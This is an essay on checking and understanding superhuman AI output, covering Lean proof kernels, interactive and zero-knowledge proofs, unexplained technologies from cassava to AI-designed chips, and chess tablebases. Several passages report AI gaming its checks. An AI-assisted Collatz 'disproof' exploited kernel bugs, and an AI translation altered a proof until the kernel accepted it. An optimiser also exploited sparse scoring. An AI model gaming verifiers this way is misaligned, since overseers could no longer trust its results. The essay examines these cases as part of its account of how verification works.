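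Lean treats proofs as objects that it can check and pass to procedures. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For example, to prove that 12 is divisible by 4, we can supply the number 3, since 12 = 4 × 3. To prove that every number divisible by 4 is even, we need a procedure that turns a proof that a number is divisible by 4 into a proof that it is even. Doubling the supplied number works. Given 3, the procedure returns 6, and 12 = 2 × 6. Lean checks that this works for every input by applying its rules to the general equation 4k = 2 × 2k.

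A small program called the kernel does this checking. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything else, including what AI models write, as "untrusted search". An AI can guess, make mistakes or even try to cheat, and the kernel should reject any step that does not follow logically. This checking also lets strangers collaborate in Lean. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check one another's work by hand.

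The kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from the stated axioms and definitions, provided that the kernel itself works correctly. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Kumar's disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel, which had a fault, and nanoda, an independently written checker.

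Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to inspect a certain expression, and a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda inspected it but wrongly accepted it. De Moura and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the problem.

There is fairly good evidence for using more than one checker, though Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find several more mistakes in the kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

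*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel for Lean that comes with a proof of its own consistency. The AI model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The kernel can check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. People still have to trust the set theory that the proof assumes and the software that runs the kernel, but this is far less to trust than 15,000 pages of human argument.

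### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, his blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version that leaves out "positive" is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

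People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the conditions of a theorem accidentally contradict each other, no case satisfies them, so the theorem is trivially true. An AI could prove it quickly and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the result would be useless.

Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks Axiom's success in proving the statement is the best evidence that it is right, presumably because a wrong list of groups would have made the theorem false. Still, the definitions are a small part of the project, about one line in every 7,700. The kernel can check the proof, but somebody must understand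 the definitions before people can rely on the theorem.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that the argument a computer checks can also differ from the one people read. An AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Someone who studied the written proof might therefore understand a different argument from the one the kernel checked.

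They also show that no computer program can remove every ambiguity from every possible mathematical text. A mathematician can still compare a particular theorem with its translation.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

The obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 1,022,117 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime in turn. You would succeed on the 169th attempt, with 1,009, and the other factor is 1,013. But if someone gives you both numbers, you can check them with one multiplication.

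The difference grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two 300-digit numbers by the method taught in schools takes 300 × 300 = 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a person could do in 25 hours at one a second. Finding two prime factors of that size by trying every smaller prime would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Much faster ways to factor numbers are known, but they are still far slower than multiplying.

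The two factors also fully explain why the large number is not prime, so checking a result can sometimes be enough to understand it fully. An AI might have found the factors by a method nobody could follow, but that would not matter to anyone who only wanted to know whether the number was prime.

Not every claim has a short proof like this. Suppose a superintelligence says that the first player can force a win in some complicated board game. Its evidence might be a table, too large for anyone to read, with a reply to every possible sequence of moves. A person might still be able to test the claim by asking questions.

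### Questioning a stronger mind

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described interactive proofs, in which a checker puts unpredictable questions to a prover. For example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. She holds the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her friend whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, her friend could only guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her excellent evidence that the balls differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

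Computer scientists call the class of problems whose answers a checker can test in this way IP. The checker can toss coins, but her time may grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The prover can have unlimited computing power. It must be able to convince her if its claim is true, and have only a small chance of doing so if the claim is false.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It includes deciding who can force a win in many board games of limited length. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE, meaning that the two classes contain the same problems. A checker with little time can therefore test answers that might take her longer than the age of the universe to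 work out.

A small example shows the main trick. Take the formula

g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy

and add up its values when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. With a hundred variables there would be 2¹⁰⁰ values, or about 10³⁰, and the checker could not add them up. She therefore deals with one variable at a time.

She first asks the prover to add the values for y = 0 and y = 1, leaving x unknown. The correct answer is 5x + 2, which equals 2 when x is 0 and 7 when x is 1, and these do add up to 9.

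Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 10. It can't give her 5x + 2, because that leads to 9, so it has to give a false formula such as 6x + 2. She picks a random value for x, say 7. The false formula gives 44, but the correct value is 37. The prover must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 44, which takes another false formula, such as 30y + 7. She picks a random value for y, say 4, and the formula gives 127. No variables are left, so she works out g(7, 4) herself. It is 99, not 127, so she knows the prover lied.

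The trick works because two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula can agree with the correct one for at most one value. If the checker picks at random from a million values each time, a false claim about a hundred variables has at most about 1 chance in 10,000 of passing all hundred rounds. Shamir showed how to turn every problem in PSPACE into similar but more elaborate calculations. The other half of his theorem is easier to prove, because a computer with enough memory can work through every possible conversation and determine whether any prover could make the checker accept.

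However, a real superintelligence would not have unlimited power. Adding up 2¹⁰⁰ values at 10¹⁸ a second would take it about 40,000 years, unless it knew a shortcut. So the theorem is useful only for claims that the superintelligence could establish itself. A checker who accepts such a claim also learns little about why it is true. She might be sure that the first player can win a game without knowing how to win it.

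### Being convinced without learning why

The colour-blind woman does not even learn which ball is red. Her record of the test lists her coin tosses and her friend's correct answers. She could have made an identical record by tossing a coin and filling in the correct answers herself, so the record contains no information about the colours. It convinces her only because she knows that her friend answered without seeing the coin.

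Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called a proof "zero-knowledge" if the checker could have produced a record like this without the prover's help. The checker learns only that the claim is true. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption is possible, every statement with a proof that is quick to check also has a zero-knowledge proof.

This applies to Lean proofs of reasonable length. A superintelligence could design a computer chip, prove that the design meets an exact specification, and convince engineers that it has such a proof without revealing how the proof works. The engineers would be right to trust that the design meets the specification, but they would learn nothing about why it does.

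Zero-knowledge proofs therefore separate checking from understanding completely. Being able to check a technology does not mean that people could ever understand it. But if they check it and still don't understand it, that is not evidence of closure either, since perhaps nobody has explained it to them. The colour-blind woman could learn which ball is red by asking her friend.

### Claims that nobody can state exactly

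All of these methods need an exact statement of what people want. For some technologies, this is easy to write. For example, an algorithm that sorts a list must return the same items in order, and a definition of "in order" takes a line or two. A superintelligence could supply a very strange sorting algorithm, and people could use it safely if they had a checked proof that it sorts correctly.

"This drug is safe" is much harder. Researchers could define harm as liver damage within a year, but a drug that caused blindness after two years would then count as safe. They could add blindness and every other harm anyone could think of, but a new drug may cause one that nobody has thought of. They would also need a mathematical model of the human body. Definitions fully determine the 26 exceptional groups, but a real liver may not behave as the model predicts. A proof would cover only the model,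 so people would need to understand real livers to judge whether the model was good enough.

Doctors can test a drug without an exact statement by giving it to people and seeing what happens. But suppose 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If the risk of that harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000. The trial is therefore good evidence that the risk is no higher than that. If ten million people then took the drug, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 cases.

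"This machine has no harmful side effects" is an even harder claim, because it covers every effect on everyone, for as long as the effects last. People could get proofs of parts of it, such as that the radiation a metre from the machine stays below a certain level, if they trusted the model of the machine. They could also ask the superintelligence to write an exact definition of "harmful". But if the definition ran to millions of lines and depended on concepts that nobody had learned, they would have to trust the definition instead of the machine.

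## Devices and remedies that worked before anyone could explain them

People usually start using something that works before they have a theory of it or an exact definition of "safe". Cooks and doctors relied on unexplained methods long before computers, and engineers can now build and test some chips that they cannot explain. Such cases are evidence about whether people need to understand a technology to make it, and whether those who start without an explanation eventually find one.

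### Cassava

Cassava is a starchy root from South America that hundreds of millions of people eat. Bitter varieties contain linamarin, a compound that releases hydrogen cyanide when damage to the root's cells exposes it to an enzyme. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, wash the pulp to separate fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and let the fibre and starch stand for about two days before baking them. These steps have a chemical explanation. Grating starts the reaction, washing carries away linamarin and cyanide, standing gives the enzyme time to work, and baking drives off hydrogen cyanide, which boils at 26 °C.

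A cook could hardly have worked out the full recipe for cassava by watching what happened after a meal. Boiling the roots removes much of the bitterness and prevents the vomiting that a large dose of cyanide causes, so anyone who tried a shorter recipe would probably have concluded that the other steps were unnecessary. But the smaller doses that remain do their damage over weeks or years. Portuguese traders took cassava from Brazil to Africa in the sixteenth century. Some people there develop konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs, after cutting the processing short, often because of drought or war.

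Methods for making cassava safe are probably thousands of years old. Chemists first prepared hydrogen cyanide in 1782, found it in cassava juice in the 1830s, and identified linamarin in the root early in the twentieth century. Doctors gathered good evidence about the cause of konzo only in the 1980s. Nearly all of the long gap between use and explanation passed before chemistry could have explained why the methods worked. Once chemists had prepared hydrogen cyanide, they took only about fifty years to find it in cassava.

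### General anaesthetics

Doctors began to use general anaesthetics when modern chemistry already existed, but scientists still cannot fully explain how the drugs work. Crawford Long, a doctor in Georgia, operated on a patient under ether in 1842. The method spread after 16 October 1846, when the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston before an audience of surgeons.

It was hard to see what anaesthetics had in common. Ether, chloroform and nitrous oxide are very different molecules, and xenon, which also works, is a single atom that hardly reacts with anything. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Halothane, which hospitals adopted in the 1950s, stops half of patients from moving during surgery at a pressure of about 0.0075 atmospheres, while nitrous oxide needs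 about 1.04, so halothane is about 140 times as potent. It is also about 160 times as soluble in oil (224 against 1.4), which means the two drugs take effect at nearly the same concentration in oil.

For most of the next century, researchers inferred that anaesthetics dissolve in the fatty membranes of nerve cells and disturb them. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the drugs also inhibit luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow, in a test tube containing no fat and at about the same concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Many proteins have oily pockets, which would explain the pattern equally well. In 2003 another group bred mice with a single change in one of the brain's receptors for GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells. Two injected anaesthetics, propofol and etomidate, had much less effect on these mice.

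Researchers have identified the main targets of several anaesthetics and have images of some drugs in their binding sites. But 180 years after Morton's demonstration, nobody has a complete explanation. Researchers still disagree about which targets matter for the inhaled gases, whether membranes play a part after all, and how changes in single cells add up to a loss of consciousness.

Anaesthetics are perhaps the closest we have to a technology that depends on something McGinn thinks humans cannot understand, which is how the brain produces consciousness. If he is right, doctors may never learn this, but they could still learn exactly how the drugs remove consciousness, just as someone can understand a light switch without knowing what light is. Progress so far has come from ordinary experiments on proteins, mice and patients, and more of these can still be done.

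### An experiment with a wheel

Some anthropologists think that traditional technologies such as bows and kayaks mostly came from small improvements that people copied without knowing why they worked. Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested this idea in 2019 by asking students in Lille to improve a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could slide in or out. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* discusses the study.

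Only two things affected how long the wheel took. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to set spinning, and weights at unequal distances move its centre of mass away from the axle, which can give it a faster start.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their results. On their last tries, the first students averaged 123.6 metres an hour, or about 29 seconds for the track, and the fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap on average. The researchers also showed every student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first students averaged 4.60 points and the fifth 4.47, both a little better than guessing.

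In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not make their wheels improve faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about the weights' distance from the axle, 17 received one about the centre of mass, 6 received both ideas, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students who inherited one of the two correct ideas understood that idea better than other students did, but understood the other idea worse. The incomplete theory probably hindered them by leading them to try fewer kinds of wheel.

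Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who was not involved in the experiment, praised it but told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none. The students avoided moving the weights in ways that would have made the wheel worse on both counts, so they were not tinkering at random. His point seems right, and it probably applies to cassava too, since cooks could at least taste whether a root was still bitter.

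The experiment gives good evidence that people can improve a device without understanding it better, but no evidence that the students couldn't have understood it. They had five tries each and earned money for fast wheels, not for good theories, and the two facts they missed can be explained in a short paragraph.

### A circuit that nobody designed

A computer can make small changes and keep the improvements much faster than a chain of students can. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how Thompson used this method in 1996 to produce a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells that a computer could rewire. Thompson used 100 of them, and a total of 1,800 bits specified what the cells did and where their signals went, which allows 2¹⁸⁰⁰ settings, or about 10⁵⁴².

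The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady five volts for one tone and zero volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the tone against a clock, but Thompson did not provide one. Each cell responded in less than five billionths of a second, while even the higher tone took at least 20,000 times as long to complete a cycle. Many people thought the task was impossible.

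The computer began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each onto the chip, and measured how much the average output differed between the two tones. For each new generation, it kept the best string and made 49 more, mostly from the higher scorers, by swapping sections between pairs and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had gone. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on a different project.

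Thompson later tried to find out which cells mattered. A program held randomly chosen cells at a constant output and left them that way if the circuit still worked, and Thompson checked the doubtful ones by eye. Only 32 cells proved necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of them constant ruined the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

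The circuit therefore depended on properties of the silicon that digital designers ignore. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and the computer had to evolve it for another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but made mistakes at 43 °C (beside a 60-watt bulb) and at 23.5 °C (with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening).

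In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a partial explanation. They could describe how loops of cells amplified a tiny timing effect into a clean output. They had ruled out several candidates for the effect but could not identify it. Few people have a reason to keep looking, because the device is a laboratory curiosity that a cheap clock could replace.

Thompson also gives a reason to expect more devices like this. To design his circuit on paper, a person would have had to track the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in it. Engineers avoid this by dividing a system into parts, limiting how the parts affect one another, and treating each part as a unit. This approach rules out designs that engineers couldn't understand, which an automated search has no need to rule out.

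### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses deep learning to design chips that send and receive radio signals. Engineers still design these chips largely by hand because overlapping physical effects make the work hard to automate, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025). Sengupta's group starts from the performance it wants and has a program work back to a layout. Deep learning speeds up the slow electromagnetic field simulations, so the program can produce in minutes a structure that conventional algorithms may need weeks to find.

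Many of the AI-designed chip layouts look random. Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025) quotes Sengupta: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Sengupta's group has built and measured some of them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Sengupta says the AI sometimes includes elements that don't work, and people have to correct them.

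A more recent case uses no machine learning. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a chip-design program by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, and his supervisor Hossein Hashemi. The program divides a chip into tiny pixels across as many as seven layers of metal and starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral. It adds or removes metal at a random pixel, simulates the result, and undoes the change unless the circuit has improved. It finishes in days or weeks, while expert teams take six months to a year. A commercial factory has made the chips, and they work. Both men say they cannot yet explain why the shapes do so well, although Hashemi has designed such chips for nearly 30 years.

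However, Chenna and Hashemi do know the relevant physics. They know where every piece of metal is, and the simulator used to evaluate each change relies on standard electromagnetic theory, so they could run it to find out what removing a particular pixel would do. Chips like these are poor candidates for closure in principle, because people can already state and use the theory that governs them. But Chenna and Hashemi don't have a short description, which a person could reason with, of which features of the pattern matter and how an engineer should change them to suit another frequency.

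The patterns may also need less explanation than they seem to. Chenna puts the number of possible layouts for a single component at 10³²⁴, about the number of patterns that 1,076 on-off pixels can make. Huge numbers of these layouts probably perform almost equally well, and the program stops at whichever good one it happens to reach. Many pixels may therefore be where they are by accident. In Thompson's circuit, 68 of the 100 cells did not matter, though nobody could have identified them from the diagram.

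Explaining the chips has not been anyone's main aim either. In August 2025 Princeton University announced a grant of nearly $10 million for Sengupta's approach, and the goals were lower costs, more creativity and more competition. Engineers who can get a better chip in a week, and can test it, have little commercial reason to spend a year finding out why it is better.

### Detector designs that physicists took apart

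Physicists tried to understand some computer-designed detectors of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. A passing wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another. The American observatory LIGO detects this by splitting a laser beam, sending the halves down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, and comparing the light that comes back.

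Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, a study that Physical Review X published in 2025, searched for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Arrangements are hard to search because a mirror is either there or not. The researchers therefore simulated a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters and let each of them vary smoothly from almost transparent to almost perfectly reflective. A mirror that became fully transparent had in effect disappeared, so the program could change the whole arrangement just by adjusting numbers. The largest grid had up to 463 of them. The program, called Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time. (It relies on numerical optimisation, not on a neural network.)

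For a fair comparison, the researchers also optimised more than 50 numbers in the design of Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors. More than 50 designs still beat Voyager, so they had to have a better arrangement and not just better settings. The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could detect mergers 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it would cover 4.1³, or about 69, times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many mergers. All these figures come from simulations, since nobody has built any of the detectors.

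Krenn and his colleagues then worked out how several of the best designs operate. Urania had already removed many parts that made no difference, and the researchers simplified three designs further by hand. Most of the designs they examined share an unusual layout, with a separate laser for each arm instead of one beam that splits in the middle. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light leaving the two outputs has opposite signs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. A mirror placed over one output then makes the laser light cancel and the signal add up at the other. A physics student could follow this, although nobody seems to have proposed it for these detectors before.

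The design for detecting supernovae contains a short cavity between two mirrors of only ten grams each. The researchers thought that light pushing on these mirrors was amplifying the signal. To check, they made every mirror in the simulation infinitely heavy, so that light could not move it. The signal was about a thousand times stronger with movable mirrors, while the noise was only slightly higher. This is good evidence for their explanation, which predicted that the signal would be weaker if light could not move the mirrors.

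The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers explain a version that is only half as sensitive as Urania's original, a loss they accepted to get a simpler arrangement. That version is still a very good detector, but their explanation leaves out the details that made the original twice as sensitive.

Even the simpler explanations may not be final. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's group, Caltech Experimental Gravity, describes the same designs but attributes the improvement in the general-purpose detector to a different mechanism from the one in the paper. Dozens of other designs have no detailed published explanation. Hanks, the editor of The Debrief, reported that many of Urania's tricks were still baffling and quoted Krenn as saying that "the task of humans is to understand what the machine has done".

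Urania's designs were probably easier to understand because they were built from mirrors, lasers and cavities. Physicists already know what each of these parts does, so they could treat a cavity as one unit and ask what it contributed. In a pattern of a thousand metal pixels, somebody first has to identify the working parts. Krenn and his colleagues also credit interpretable representations and automatic pruning for their success. This suggests that people can influence how understandable an automated design will be by choosing its parts.

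Knowing the physics also helped the researchers catch bad designs that scored well. When they scored the detectors at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs that were very sensitive at exactly those frequencies but performed poorly in between. They prevented this by testing 100 frequencies in each range. They also found that the simplified designs with very short cavities would have too much noise from heat in the mirrors, so they redesigned them with cavities at least five metres long.

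### Drugs, proteins and materials

In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to predict which ones stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They then used it to screen about 6,000 known compounds and found a failed diabetes drug, which they named halicin. Halicin killed many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist most antibiotics. The network's prediction didn't explain how the drug worked, but laboratory tests in the same study suggested that halicin kills bacteria by disrupting the differences in charge and acidity across their membranes that they need to stay alive.

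AI may also shorten the wait for explanations. In 2025, researchers from McMaster University and MIT reported that a different program had predicted the bacterial proteins targeted by another new antibiotic, enterololin. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction, which the biologists could check without knowing how the program had arrived at it.

Since 2020, AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has predicted the folded shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. Biologists use its predictions every day, and they know the forces that make a protein fold. But the program does not show them the steps by which a protein folds, or give them a short rule for getting from its sequence to its shape, and there may be no such rule.

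Even without computers, people have discovered materials they cannot fully explain. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered that certain ceramics containing copper lose all electrical resistance at temperatures unusually high for a superconductor. Manufacturers now make wires and powerful magnets from such ceramics, but forty years later physicists still have no generally accepted theory of why they superconduct. The quantum theory of electrons and atoms presumably covers the ceramics, but its equations are too hard to solve for so many interacting electrons, and physicists disagree about which simplified version would still capture the cause of the superconductivity.

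### What a late explanation shows

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it 46 years later, in 1957. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and it took 72 years, until 1971, for John Vane to show that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. The fact that a radio chip has gone unexplained for a few years is therefore weak evidence that people can't explain it.

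A phenomenon can seem hopeless to explain for decades and still turn out to be understandable. Einstein, Feynman and several other famous physicists tried and failed to explain superconductivity before the theory of 1957, which physics students now learn. But people remember solved puzzles, so a list of famous cases probably exaggerates how often explanations are found.

These technologies also differ from a dog's car, which engineers understand but could not explain to the dog. Nobody understood ether, Thompson's circuit or Chenna's chips when they first worked, so there was no explanation to give. These cases show that people can own and depend on technologies that no one understands, and that a superintelligence could probably give us many more just by searching faster. They do not show what would happen if the superintelligence understood a device and tried to teach us. Chess engines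 are a somewhat closer test of that situation.

People who took aspirin in 1950 could not have known whether an explanation of how it worked was twenty years away or would never come, but partial progress is some evidence that an explanation will come. Research on anaesthetics has moved from the finding that more potent anaesthetics dissolve more readily in olive oil to particular proteins, and then to the places where the drugs attach to them. We would expect this progress if the rest can be understood too.

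## What people can and cannot learn from superhuman chess

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn from a much stronger player. Rating lists put the best programs at least 700 Elo points above the world champion. With a gap that large, the champion would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games, though this estimate is rough because people and programs mostly play in separate pools. Learning is also easy to measure, by checking whether a player finds the right move. Professionals have a strong incentive to learn because they compete for money, and for decades they have prepared with programs that can beat them.

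The best examples of chess that nobody understands come from endgames, when only a few pieces remain.

### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces and records the result of each with perfect play. Programmers compute it backwards. Suppose White has a king and a queen, and Black has only a king. The program works as follows:

1. List every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Because many arrangements are mirror images, there are fewer than 40,000 to consider.
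2. Mark the positions in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a marked position.
4. Mark every position with Black to move in which Black has a legal move but every such move leads to a marked position.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, keeping count of the moves, until there is nothing new to mark. Everything left over is a draw.

For example, put White's king on c6, White's queen on h7 and Black's king on c8, with Black to move. Black can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives mate on b7 or d7. Both of Black's moves lose, so the program marks the position in step 4. If White's king is on c5 instead and White is to move, moving the king to c6 reaches the marked position, so the program records a mate in two.

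The method hardly changes with more pieces, but each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by about sixty or more. Complete tables now exist for up to seven pieces, covering about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions. In 2025 the free chess site Lichess added a partial eight-piece table, which it describes in *Op1*. The table covers 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that people reach in real games. The files were so large that the collaborators shipped them across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

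### Wins that nobody can follow

The longest known forced win in chess with eight pieces on the board takes 584 moves, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). Marc Bourzutschky, the physicist who found it, counts moves only until a decisive capture or promotion, so checkmate would take longer. The seven-piece record is 517 moves by the same measure and 549 moves when counting to checkmate. Many people had expected an eight-piece win of more than 1,000 moves, because the record had roughly doubled with each added piece, a pattern that *Eight-piece tablebases*, an article on chess.com, calls Haworth's Law. By Bourzutschky's measure, the new record is only 13 per cent longer than the old one, although his search left out endings with pawns.

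A Dutch chess writer who played through a 262-move win thought a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the game the day before. The pieces move around the board for a hundred moves or more with no visible progress before White wins.

Length alone doesn't explain this. A king and two knights may need 115 moves to beat a king and a pawn, but Alexey Troitsky worked out much of that ending by hand early in the twentieth century, and ChessBase reports that the tables confirmed much of his analysis. In his plan, one knight blocks the pawn while White's other pieces drive the enemy king towards a corner, and then the blocking knight joins them to give mate. Someone who knows the plan can see what most of the moves are for. Nobody has found a similar plan for the 549-move win.

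Players have tried to learn from the tables since the 1970s. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, had computed the ending of queen against rook, which the side with the queen can win within 31 moves from all but a few special positions. His machine defended with the rook against Walter Browne, the US champion. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again, and won the rook on the fiftieth move. So a strong player could learn to win, though he took far more moves than he needed.

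A harder case was two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that they thought would save the knight's side, and players believed them for more than a century. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win anyway, though it can take them 66 moves to capture the knight. In the 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, arranged for the endgame expert John Roycroft to spend months studying this ending with the table. Roycroft learned to recognise stages in the win, but he could not turn the whole win into rules that would let a person play it reliably.

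Michie attributed such failures to the limits of human memory and calculation. A machine can play an ending perfectly by looking up each position, which takes a huge memory and almost no calculation, or by searching ahead from the rules, which takes little memory and a huge amount of calculation. People can do neither, so they have to combine a modest number of patterns with a few moves of calculation. Michie called this region between the two extremes the "human window". The ending of king and pawn against king falls inside it, because a few rules that children learn settle most positions. Some of the longest wins may have no description that fits the window.

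However, nobody has shown that a cleverer mind would understand these wins either. A tablebase gives results without explaining them, and without one, strong chess engines often do no better than people in these positions. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position that Black can win by force, which an engine running at full speed rated as only slightly better for Black. The comparison with a dog that cannot understand a car assumes that someone else does understand the car, but there may be no person or machine that understands these wins.

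The long wins are also clearly out of reach in practice but not in principle. People know the complete theory, which is the rules of chess and the five steps above. They could check any entry in the table by hand, but going through all the seven-piece positions at one a second would take about 13 million years.

### What AlphaZero has in common with human players

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is closer to a mind that people could learn from. Given only the rules, it learned chess by playing against itself and soon beat the strongest conventional engine. Its neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores the suggestions several moves ahead.

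AlphaZero learned chess without using human games, yet it rediscovered many of the openings that people had played for centuries. Grandmasters can usually explain what is good about its moves, even when they would not have chosen them. They also adopted some of its strategies, such as advancing the pawn at the edge of the board early and giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside the network, which computes thousands of internal numbers for each position. In probing, their main method, they tested whether a simple formula could use these numbers to predict something a chess player would care about, such as which side has the more valuable pieces. If the formula works on new positions, the network must hold that information in a fairly accessible form. Many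 human concepts passed this test. The study's 2021 preprint adds that many of them appeared at around the same stage of training as a rapid improvement in opening play.

This is good evidence that superhuman chess relies partly on familiar ideas. But probing can find only the concepts that people think to look for, so it can't show what else is in the network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. The early layers of its network encoded human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. They describe the deeper layers as "alien". That may be right, but a network could also use a human concept early on and then discard it, much as someone adding up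 a bill can forget the separate prices once they have the total.

### Teaching four grandmasters

In the most direct test so far, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that human players lack, then tried to teach them to some of the best players in the world (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, enough to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so the disagreement probably reflected something AlphaZero had learned late and with difficulty. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected.

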